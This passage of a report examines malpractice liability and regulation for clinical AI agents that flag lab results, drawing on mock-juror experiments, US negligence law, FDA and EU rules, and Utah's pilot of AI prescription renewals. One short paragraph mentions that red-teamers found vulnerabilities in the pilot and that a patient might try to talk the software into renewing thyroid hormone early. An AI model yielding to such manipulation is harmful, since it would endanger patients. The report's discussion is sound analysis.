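Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published one of these experiments in NEJM AI in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In one case he missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other he missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist used an AI system that had either found or missed the abnormality, and some readers also learned the system's error rates.

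| Version of the brain bleed case | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed the bleed too, and jurors knew its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The exact figure in the last row comes from *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), which also reports that 78.7% sided with the patient in the lung case when AI had found the cancer.

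Rejecting a correct AI flag reduced the radiologist's support among readers by about 17 percentage points compared with having no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, his support rose by only about six points, which could be due to chance because fewer than 300 people read each version. On these figures, AI hurts a doctor who wrongly overrules it more than it helps one who makes the same mistake.

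Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rates. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and that knowing the error rates corrects this. His explanation makes sense when the radiologist contradicted the AI, but less sense for the fall from 50% to 33%, where the two agreed. Those jurors learned the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. If that rate was low, they may have thought it reasonable to trust an all-clear.

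For a background agent, the helpful figure would be the share of its flags that are false, which was 85% in the earlier example of a laboratory with 10,000 results a day. Jurors who knew this rate might forgive a doctor for dismissing a flag, but only if the hospital had measured it. They might be less forgiving if the flag was for a potassium of 6.1, which a doctor can check in a minute, than if it was for a faint shadow on a scan.

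The same group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read a version of the brain bleed case in which the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. When he had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When he had also read it beforehand without AI, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. That share is close to the one in the first experiment when no AI was used, so an independent first reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. It is not known whether a double reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

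This remedy doesn't suit a background agent, because the flag usually reaches the doctor before she has seen the result. The nearest equivalent would be a short written reason for overruling the flag, but no experiment seems to have tested whether that would persuade jurors.

### Accepting or rejecting a recommendation

Other experiments cover treatment advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to suggest doses. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so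 a higher rating means less risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with US adults in 2023 and added German adults and German doctors. The doctors stood in for the independent, court-appointed experts who largely decide in Germany whether care was negligent.

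| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the unusual dose and gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected the standard dose and gave the unusual one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

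(The article prints the German doctors' second rating as 60.07, which must be a misprint for 6.07.)

Every group judged the doctor most harshly for rejecting standard advice. Rejecting unusual advice in favour of standard care was not clearly safer for the doctor than accepting it. Tobia and colleagues point out that the advice was wrong for the patient whenever the doctor accepted it, and right whenever the doctor rejected it. People therefore judged following bad advice more leniently than overruling good advice.

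Tacconelli and colleagues present their US result as a replication. The four ratings fell in the same order as in the first study, but the gap between the best and worst shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people. Either way, the penalty for rejecting advice looks smaller than it did in the first study.

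Most of the physicians interviewed in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) said they would completely disregard AI that disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. Experiments suggest this is a poor way to limit liability when the AI recommends standard care, as most flags about abnormal blood results would.

All these jurors read a short text alone, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating, and the researchers told them that the patient had been harmed. Most real malpractice claims settle before trial, but the experiments are still relevant because lawyers negotiate settlements based partly on what a jury would probably do. The percentages should not, however, be read as the odds of losing a case.

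### What a US patient has to prove

A patient who sues for negligence in the US must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the care fell below the accepted standard, and that this injured her. Courts traditionally defined the standard by custom, meaning what other doctors normally do, as shown by expert witnesses. Some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked whether most doctors would have made the same decision, so the choice of standard may matter little here.

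Customary practice could still help a doctor who dismissed a flag if her colleagues also dismiss most flags. But an expert witness might not accept that the colleagues were right. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, reviewers working from the records judged most rejections of red alerts unjustified, and an expert witness would also work largely from records.

Causation may be harder to prove. If a patient's kidneys failed after a doctor ignored an alert, the doctor's lawyer could cite the randomised trials in which kidney alerts did not improve outcomes. That argument would fail for an ignored potassium of 7.0, which doctors can treat quickly, and would be weak for a missed cancer.

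The next table applies the experiments and the negligence standard to a background agent. The last column is an interpretation, since no court has ruled on such an agent.

| Flag | Clinician | How the patient could come to harm | Who is likely to take the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | The correct treatment has a bad side effect | Probably nobody |
| Right | Overrules or ignores it | High potassium goes untreated | The clinician, and perhaps the hospital if the flag went to the wrong person |
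| Wrong | Follows it | The doctor stops a heart drug because of a spoiled sample | The clinician, though jurors may be lenient; the vendor is hard to sue |
| Wrong | Overrules or ignores it | The false flag delayed care for someone else | Probably nobody |

A doctor who thought only about lawsuits would follow nearly every flag. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and tests to protect themselves. If an agent flags potassium results, doctors could end up sending every patient with a potassium of 6.1 to hospital on a Friday night, including those whose samples were spoiled. Fear of lawsuits would also give reviewers, who already miss many errors in AI drafts, another reason to approve what the software proposes.

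The table leaves out cases where the agent fails to flag a real problem. In the brain bleed experiment, half of the jurors still sided with the patient when the AI had missed the bleed, so the lack of a flag may offer a doctor little protection.

### Flags as evidence

When a radiologist misses a tumour without AI, the scan is the only evidence, and experts can disagree about how visible the tumour was. A background agent leaves a record of what it flagged, when, and who received it. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions already keep permanent records of AI findings on images. Clinicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with AI, especially if the health record stored its advice.

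The number of such entries grows quickly. If a doctor receives 20 flags a day, 15% of them true, and works 220 days a year, she will see 4,400 flags, of which 660 are true. If she wrongly dismisses only 1% of the true ones, she will leave about seven dated records a year of having overruled a correct warning. Most will cause no harm, but one that does can be enough for a lawsuit, and the jury will see that flag without the 3,740 false ones she had to sort through that year.

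She could reduce the risk by spending five minutes on each flag instead of two, but that would take an extra hour a day, or about four 15-minute appointments. A patient who waits longer for one of those appointments may also come to harm, but no record will connect that harm to the flags. The threat of a lawsuit therefore pushes doctors to spend more time on flagged patients than is best for their patients as a whole.

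A complete record can also protect a doctor. A note that she phoned the patient at 6:15 pm and arranged a repeat test shows why she dismissed the flag. A log that stores only "opened" or "dismissed" could make her look negligent even if she acted on the result, as it would have in the veterans' clinics.

### Suing the hospital or the vendor

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, including some outside medicine. Patients can sue a hospital for installing or maintaining software badly. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the claim was that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. A hospital could face a similar claim if it let its agent keep searching for an old laboratory code, so that the agent silently stopped flagging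 potassium results.

Vendors are harder to sue. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability law to software because it is not a physical object, and federal approval of some devices blocks claims in state courts. Patients usually have to identify a specific design defect, not just show that the software gave a wrong answer. This is harder with language models because a wrong answer may not recur when an expert reruns the same input.

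Some claims do get past this stage. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led doctors to think they had scheduled a drug when they had not. Agents in PhysicianBench made a similar error when they wrote an action in the note but never placed the order.

The closest published case to an ignored or missing flag is *Sampson v. HeartWise*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023. According to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart tests because his father had died of an inherited heart defect. HeartWise's software labelled his ultrasound measurements "normal", and his mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. Less than three weeks later, he died of an inherited heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had looked at the ultrasound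 images themselves before his death.

The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise, partly because, according to Mello and Guha, its licence left final decisions to the doctors. However, the court revived a claim that HeartWise had committed fraud in how it advertised its programme. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, on the procedural ground that the lower court had never properly considered them. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports only that the developer was not held liable, which leaves out the revived fraud claim.

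The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, suggests that vendors state in marketing and training that their tools only supplement a doctor's judgement. Such wording shifts risk to the clinician, even when the hospital has given her no time to exercise that judgement.

Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals negotiate indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover the other's losses. The developer would pay for errors in the model's output, and the hospital would pay for poor deployment or misuse. It is hard to tell these apart when a hospital builds its own agent on a vendor's platform. If the agent proposes potassium for a patient whose level is already too high, the fault could lie in the model or in the hospital's instructions. These clauses only divide losses between the developer and the hospital, so a patient can still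 sue her doctor.

Two rulings in 2026 may make vendors easier to investigate, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* reports. In March, a federal court in Minnesota partly granted a request for UnitedHealth's documents about nH Predict, an algorithm that patients' families say the insurer used to cut off payment for care. In September, a Texas appeals court refused a petition from Acclarent, which makes a navigation system for sinus surgery, in a dispute over redacted documents. Neither court decided who was at fault, and neither system flags laboratory results. But a doctor who wants to tell a jury how often an agent is wrong may need similar documents.

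### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the person in the doctor's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the companies behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although their instruments had given misleading readings.

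Research on medical AI fits her argument. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as controlling the technology. They found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. A doctor on call on a Friday evening is recorded as the person who dismissed the flag, even though she did not choose the agent, set its threshold or decide that she would cover 20 clinics' flags alone.

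US medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, hold that the physician remains responsible for care that involves AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents them, adopted guidance with this position in 2024. A contract with a vendor can't change this, because a board can act against a doctor's licence without a lawsuit.

There is a good case for the boards' position. When a named doctor is responsible, the patient has someone who must explain the decision. The Houston study of veterans also suggests that results can be missed when two people could each assume the other was responsible. Responsibility gives a doctor grounds to reject the agent's proposals, too. If the hospital or vendor were solely responsible, an administrator could reasonably ask why she was slowing things down by rejecting them. The American Medical Association likewise wants AI to support physicians'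 judgement, not replace it. Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* reports that the association opposes autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for physicians.

The disagreement is largely about whether the doctor can really reject the tool's advice. Asharq Al-Awsat's article argues that oversight requires understanding the tool's limits and having the time and authority to reject its advice. It is fair to hold a doctor responsible if she meets those conditions, as she would with five flags a day and the full chart in front of her. She wouldn't meet them with 200 flags a day and no way to see which records the agent read, and blaming her then wouldn't make later patients safer.

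### Proposals for sharing liability

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says providers in most US states remain liable when they use AI. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes him in October 2026 describing a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control agents and be responsible for them. Mello and Guha wrote in 2024 that hospitals were in a buyer's market and could bargain for good terms. Anderson's account suggests that such bargaining is no longer easy, at least with the largest developers. He also said that Utah was considering shared liability, and that one company testing AI prescription renewals there had taken out malpractice insurance.

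*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes a framework the AMA published in October 2026, which divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets vendors' indemnification clauses. In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield physicians when AI harms a patient even though they used it as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data, and hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors if they required the use of the product.

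The AMA's best example is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may have no way to verify. The trimethoprim prescription in another organisation's system is one such case. But "as intended" is vague. If the intended use is to review and sign a queued order, a doctor who signs without reading could claim the liability protection, which would remove one of her reasons to check. The AMA represents the physicians who would be protected, so the AMA's wording deserves scrutiny.

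In June 2026, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026), the Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of malpractice, warned that current British law could make doctors fully liable for AI errors. It gave the example of a system that wrongly recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin, causing a severe bleed. It wants the government to treat AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers would share the liability. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against hospitals in England, is drafting guidance. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

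Making vendors pay would give them good reason to flag more, because a missed problem can lead to a large claim while a false flag costs them almost nothing. These proposals do not seem to address this. In the laboratory with 10,000 results a day, lowering specificity from 95% to 90% would add 495 false flags a day for clinicians to read. A better rule would also hold whoever sets the threshold responsible for the burden of false flags. A hospital could write this into its contract by requiring the vendor to keep the share of flags that are correct above an agreed level, measured on the hospital's own patients.

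## What regulators require before software may flag, propose or act

Unlike a lawsuit, regulation can keep unsafe software off the market before it harms anyone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. But Congress exempted much clinical decision support from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, so some background agents could reach clinicians without FDA review.

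### The four US criteria

Software that advises clinicians is exempt if it meets all four of the Act's criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
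3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency currently reads these criteria. It replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction that removed leftover wording about time-critical decisions from two pages.

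The January changes mostly loosened the test. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that in 2022 the FDA wanted software to offer more than one option. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate, as well as some risk scores. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* (2026), it also removed most of the language that automatically excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion, and now weighs urgency under the fourth. Many of the guidance's examples still list urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", so this change may matter less than it seems.

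### A potassium of 6.1 under each criterion

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that reads the Friday evening potassium of 6.1 and proposes treatment. The FDA treats the number as medical information once it is in the EHR, and the guidance uses a potassium of 4.0 as an example. Software inside the laboratory's analyser, which turns an electrical response into a potassium level, fails the first criterion and is a device.

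The FDA defines a "pattern" as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, so a single result is not one. But the agent also looks up earlier results, and the FDA concedes that there is a continuum between single and continuous sampling. In the FDA's examples, software can be exempt if it interprets a hospital patient's daily basic blood panel, which includes potassium, and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. Software that analyses repeated readings of troponin, a marker of heart damage, over 24 hours is a device, as is software that monitors hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. Five potassium results taken weeks apart are very unlikely to count as a pattern, but the values that a creatinine alert compares over 48 hours are closer to being one.

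The second criterion is easy to meet for the patient's own data, such as her drug list and diagnoses, but harder for the medical knowledge that the agent applies to them. The FDA accepts guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and similar material. In one of its examples, software counts as a device because nobody can verify that its information comes from accepted sources. An agent that retrieves the kidney guideline and quotes the relevant passage is more likely to meet the criterion than one that relies on what the model learned in training. The FDA also wants developers to keep their sources up to date, so an agent that still used the guideline's text from before July 2026 would not meet that expectation.

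Under the third criterion, a list of next steps, even a ranked one, counts as supporting a clinician, but a specific "directive" does not. When only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the device rules against the software even though it may legally be a device.

The new tolerance for single recommendations is least useful for the most dangerous results. At a potassium of 6.1 it probably does not help, because the doctor could reasonably repeat the test the next day, send the patient to hospital that evening or stop ramipril, depending on how ill she is. An agent that offered only "stop ramipril" would leave out other appropriate options. At 7.0 urgent treatment may be the only sensible response, but the software does not qualify because the decision is time-critical.

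This agent falls between two examples in the guidance, both involving the heart drug digoxin, which is more dangerous when potassium is low. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can be exempt, but it is a device if it reads a patient's digoxin level, estimates the likelihood of poisoning and indicates the antidote for those at high risk.

The fourth criterion has two parts, and the first is time. The FDA assumes that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It gives no general cut-off in hours, but one of its examples is a heart risk score that becomes a device when it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, and Cooley describes recommendations that need a response within 24 hours as falling under device regulation. The UK kidney guideline recommends repeating the test within a day when potassium is moderately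 raised, so a result of 6.1 is almost exactly at the 24-hour boundary. A result of 6.5 or more is clearly urgent enough to cross it, and the same agent would receive both.

A vendor could avoid the problem by restricting the agent to mild results and leaving the laboratory to phone in severe ones. That might be good design, but the exemption would give vendors an incentive to leave out the patients who most need a fast response.

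The second part is whether the doctor can review the reasoning. The FDA recommends a plain-language summary of how the software works, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, along with the facts about the patient and anything missing. It does not ask for a way to read a language model's reasons from its internal numbers, which nobody can do. An agent that handles potassium results could show the result, the earlier values, the creatinine, the drug list and the guideline passage, and warn that it cannot see prescriptions held by other organisations. A doctor could check all that in a couple of minutes.

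Another FDA example raises a harder problem for language models. It describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The FDA considers it a device, partly because the clinician cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation. A language model can list reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not be what produced it. Sentinel, the home-monitoring agent, sometimes gave the same reading different urgency levels, so the facts in the record cannot fully explain its answers. The FDA has not published an example that settles whether a written explanation from a language model is enough.

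All four criteria also depend on what the developer intends. The fourth is whether the software is designed so that a clinician can review the advice, and software that meets it still does so when a hospital gives one doctor 200 flags a day. The test does not measure whether doctors review anything. In the Biro experiment, they had every opportunity to check the drafted messages and still missed two-thirds of the planted errors.

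Cooley criticises the FDA for citing only a 2004 aeronautics conference paper to support its concern about automation bias. Newer medical evidence supports the concern but not the FDA's emphasis on urgency. In the Pakistani trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. If doctors over-rely on software even when they have time, exempting non-urgent advice leaves much of the risk unaddressed.

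### From a flag to an unsigned order

The FDA's current test does not mention degrees of autonomy, but they affect its result. The table applies the guidance to the same agent at four levels of autonomy. The last column gives the nearest position on a scale the FDA suggested in an August 2026 discussion paper, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes it. The placements are an interpretation, since the FDA has not ruled on such an agent.

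| What the agent does | Likely status under the January 2026 guidance | Position on the proposed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a potassium of 6.1 for review | Exempt if the result is not urgent | Informational, non-directive |
| Lists next steps with the evidence | Exempt if not urgent and the doctor can check the basis | Informational, non-directive or action-directing |
| Queues an order to stop ramipril | Unclear, closer to a device | Action-taking, clinician-supervised |
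| Stops ramipril without a signature | Device | Action-taking, fully autonomous |

Software that only flags a result can still count as a device if the result is urgent. Under the guidance, devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician, which describes the sepsis alerts that many hospitals already use. A flag for a potassium of 7.0 would also fit that description.

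Orders that software fills in and leaves for a clinician to sign are the hardest to classify. The FDA exempts sets of standard orders for a clinician to choose from, and it accepts a proposed treatment plan that a clinician should "review, revise, and finalize". None of its examples is a pre-filled order. A vendor could argue that such an order is exempt because nothing happens until the doctor signs, but a single pre-filled order is close to a directive. The case for exemption is stronger for a repeat blood test than for stopping a heart drug, because repeating the test is often the only sensible first step.

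An order that software places without a clinician's signature fails the third criterion because the software replaces the clinician's judgement, and the fourth because no clinician reviews the basis for the order. It fails both even if the order is harmless. The FDA considers the risk of the action later, when it decides how much evidence it wants.

### What the FDA accepts as evidence

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Most software it reviews goes through the 510(k) process, in which the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This does not necessarily require a trial.

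UpDoc, an app the FDA cleared in December 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, under a plan their clinician has set. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The agency relied on the app's similarity to an older insulin-dosing system called d-Nav, along with usability studies with patients and clinicians, software tests, a risk analysis and cybersecurity documents.

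Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model only handles the conversation. Engineers can test a fixed algorithm exhaustively, but the conversation is harder to test. If a patient says her blood sugar is "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the dose will be wrong even though the algorithm works correctly. The FDA's summary gives no error rate for the conversation.

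The clearance also includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets the developer make specified changes later without a new application. UpDoc's plan covers six kinds of change, such as new insulin products, other languages and new ways to import glucose readings. The dosing must stay deterministic and every automated test must pass. A hospital's potassium agent could follow the same design, with a language model gathering facts from the notes and an ordinary program applying the potassium protocol. UpDoc would not be a precedent for an agent whose language model chose the treatment.

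There is no settled standard for that kind of agent. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency expressly says that the paper is not guidance and does not set expectations for evidence. It asked for comments by 19 October and received hundreds, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices appeared in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later.

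The FDA's discussion paper would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Booking a needless blood test would score low on harm even if the agent did it alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA rates software that independently prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection as less risky than software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

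The FDA suggests testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors. The first stage is benchmarking in up to ten areas, including whether the software recognises emergencies, indicates uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and answers repeated questions consistently. Agents would be tested in an extra area, which includes recognising when a tool has returned an error and pausing for a human before an irreversible action. The developer would have to test the finished product as hospitals will use it, because a score for the model alone would not count.

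The second stage checks performance in more realistic conditions. It could involve past cases, silent testing (which the FDA calls shadow deployment), actors playing patients, clinicians judging the output, or a prospective study. The choice would depend on the device and its risk, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The first four methods would not have detected the problem in the kidney alert trials, where the alerts were accurate but patients did no better.

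According to Innolitics, under one proposal the FDA would count unnecessary escalation as a failure along with missed emergencies, so software that sent everyone to hospital would score badly. This would help reduce false alarms, which liability law gives vendors little reason to prevent.

The most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The Innolitics article argues strongly that it should, on the grounds that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one population, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid to help companies through FDA review, but the argument has merit, especially for rare errors that no affordable trial could find. Monitoring also depends on someone noticing the errors, and a system that relies on staff reports, like Penda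 Health's, could miss many of them.

Developers now have less official advice. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The decision support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

### The European Union

The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Its 2017 Medical Device Regulation generally treats software as a device if the developer intends it for diagnosing, monitoring or treating individual patients, but not if it only stores or transmits records. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa, or in class IIb if a decision could seriously worsen the patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

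A wrong decision about potassium can kill, so a literal reading of the regulation would put the potassium agent in class III. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group also takes account of how far the software determines the decision. For a critical condition, it suggests class IIa for software that informs care, IIb for software that drives it and III for software that diagnoses or treats. An agent that only flags results might therefore be class IIa, while one that cancelled ramipril by itself would probably be class III. From class IIa upwards, an independent notified body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. Hospitals that build an agent for their own use can avoid much of this, but they have to justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

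The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes medical devices that must be assessed by a notified body. Almost any agent that proposes treatment would qualify. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

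Awareness is a weak remedy, because flawed advice misled AI-trained doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Article 26 of the Act may do more good. It requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that left one doctor to clear 200 flags a night would struggle to show that it had supported her. Neither article requires a clinician to approve each action, so the Act does not in itself forbid orders that no clinician has signed.

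These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as the triage of emergency patients. An agent that sorted patients in an emergency department might therefore face the duties sooner than the potassium agent. The device regulation already applies to both.

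### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has instead relaxed its own rules for one company under state supervision. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed with Doctronic, a New York startup, to let software renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* dates the signing to October 2025. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026, and Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme that allows an AI system to take part legally in renewal decisions. The term in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is 12 months from signing,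 so the pilot was due to end in October 2026 unless extended.

The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. Covered conditions include high blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid disease (Medical Economics, 2026). If the software finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The system is not a background agent, because the patient starts the process, but it is relevant here because it would let software act without a signature.

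Doctronic's software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled or addictive drugs. According to The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox*, it is supposed to pass the request to a clinician when it detects a clinical concern. A physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew drugs in that class on its own. After that, physicians review a random sample of about 10%.

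According to an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the pilot was still in its first phase about three months after the tool went live, and a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. Early headlines about AI prescribing without doctors were therefore premature. The office had received two monthly reports and had not been told of any serious safety incident. Where clinicians had disagreed with the software, Doctronic rated the risk to patients from none to "minor-to-moderate". The office did not give the number of renewals or disagreements, so an error rate cannot be calculated.

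The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because most of those measurements come in later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages. Doctronic claims that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure covers treatment plans rather than renewals, and it does not measure how serious the mismatches were in the other 1%.

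According to Brian Anderson, one company testing renewals in Utah has malpractice insurance, which would help a harmed patient recover money. Insurance does not show that the software is safe, although an insurer that expected many claims would presumably charge more or refuse coverage.

Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system (red-teaming) found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs. Those stops are a reasonable protection against the worst kind of abuse, but other drugs can also cause harm. For example, some people take thyroid hormone to lose weight, and a patient might try to persuade the software to renew a prescription early.

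Critics also have concerns about the pilot beyond its security. According to Dinsmore, the main legal concern is software practising medicine, which state law reserves for licensed professionals. The pilot also conflicts with the American Medical Association's opposition to autonomous AI. A critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) appreciated the attempt to streamline access to medicines but had reservations about the plan.

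The strongest clinical worry is missing records. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in May 2026 whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the EHR of the patient's usual clinic, and compared the software's information with what human prescribers usually have when they renew a drug. Suppose the woman with a potassium of 6.1 asked for more ramipril on Friday evening, before anyone had phoned her. Software that relied on her answers could find that she takes the drug as prescribed and feels well, and renew it. The office's comparison is fair, because a doctor covering for a colleague may also approve a renewal without checking the latest blood test. But her own practice has the result, and a background agent there could have blocked the renewal.

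Utah can relax its own licensing rules, but it cannot waive federal device law. Under the FDA's interpretation, software that makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals is a device, and software that replaces a clinician's judgement also fails to qualify for the exemption. The office does not mention any FDA review in its account of the pilot.

### Whether 250 reviews could reveal a rare error

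The 250 reviews per drug class are a sensible way to find common mistakes, but far too few to find rare ones. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. In a drug class with 10,000 renewals a year, that would mean up to 120 serious errors annually.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance that 250 renewals include at least one | Renewals needed for a 95% chance |
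|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 30,000 |

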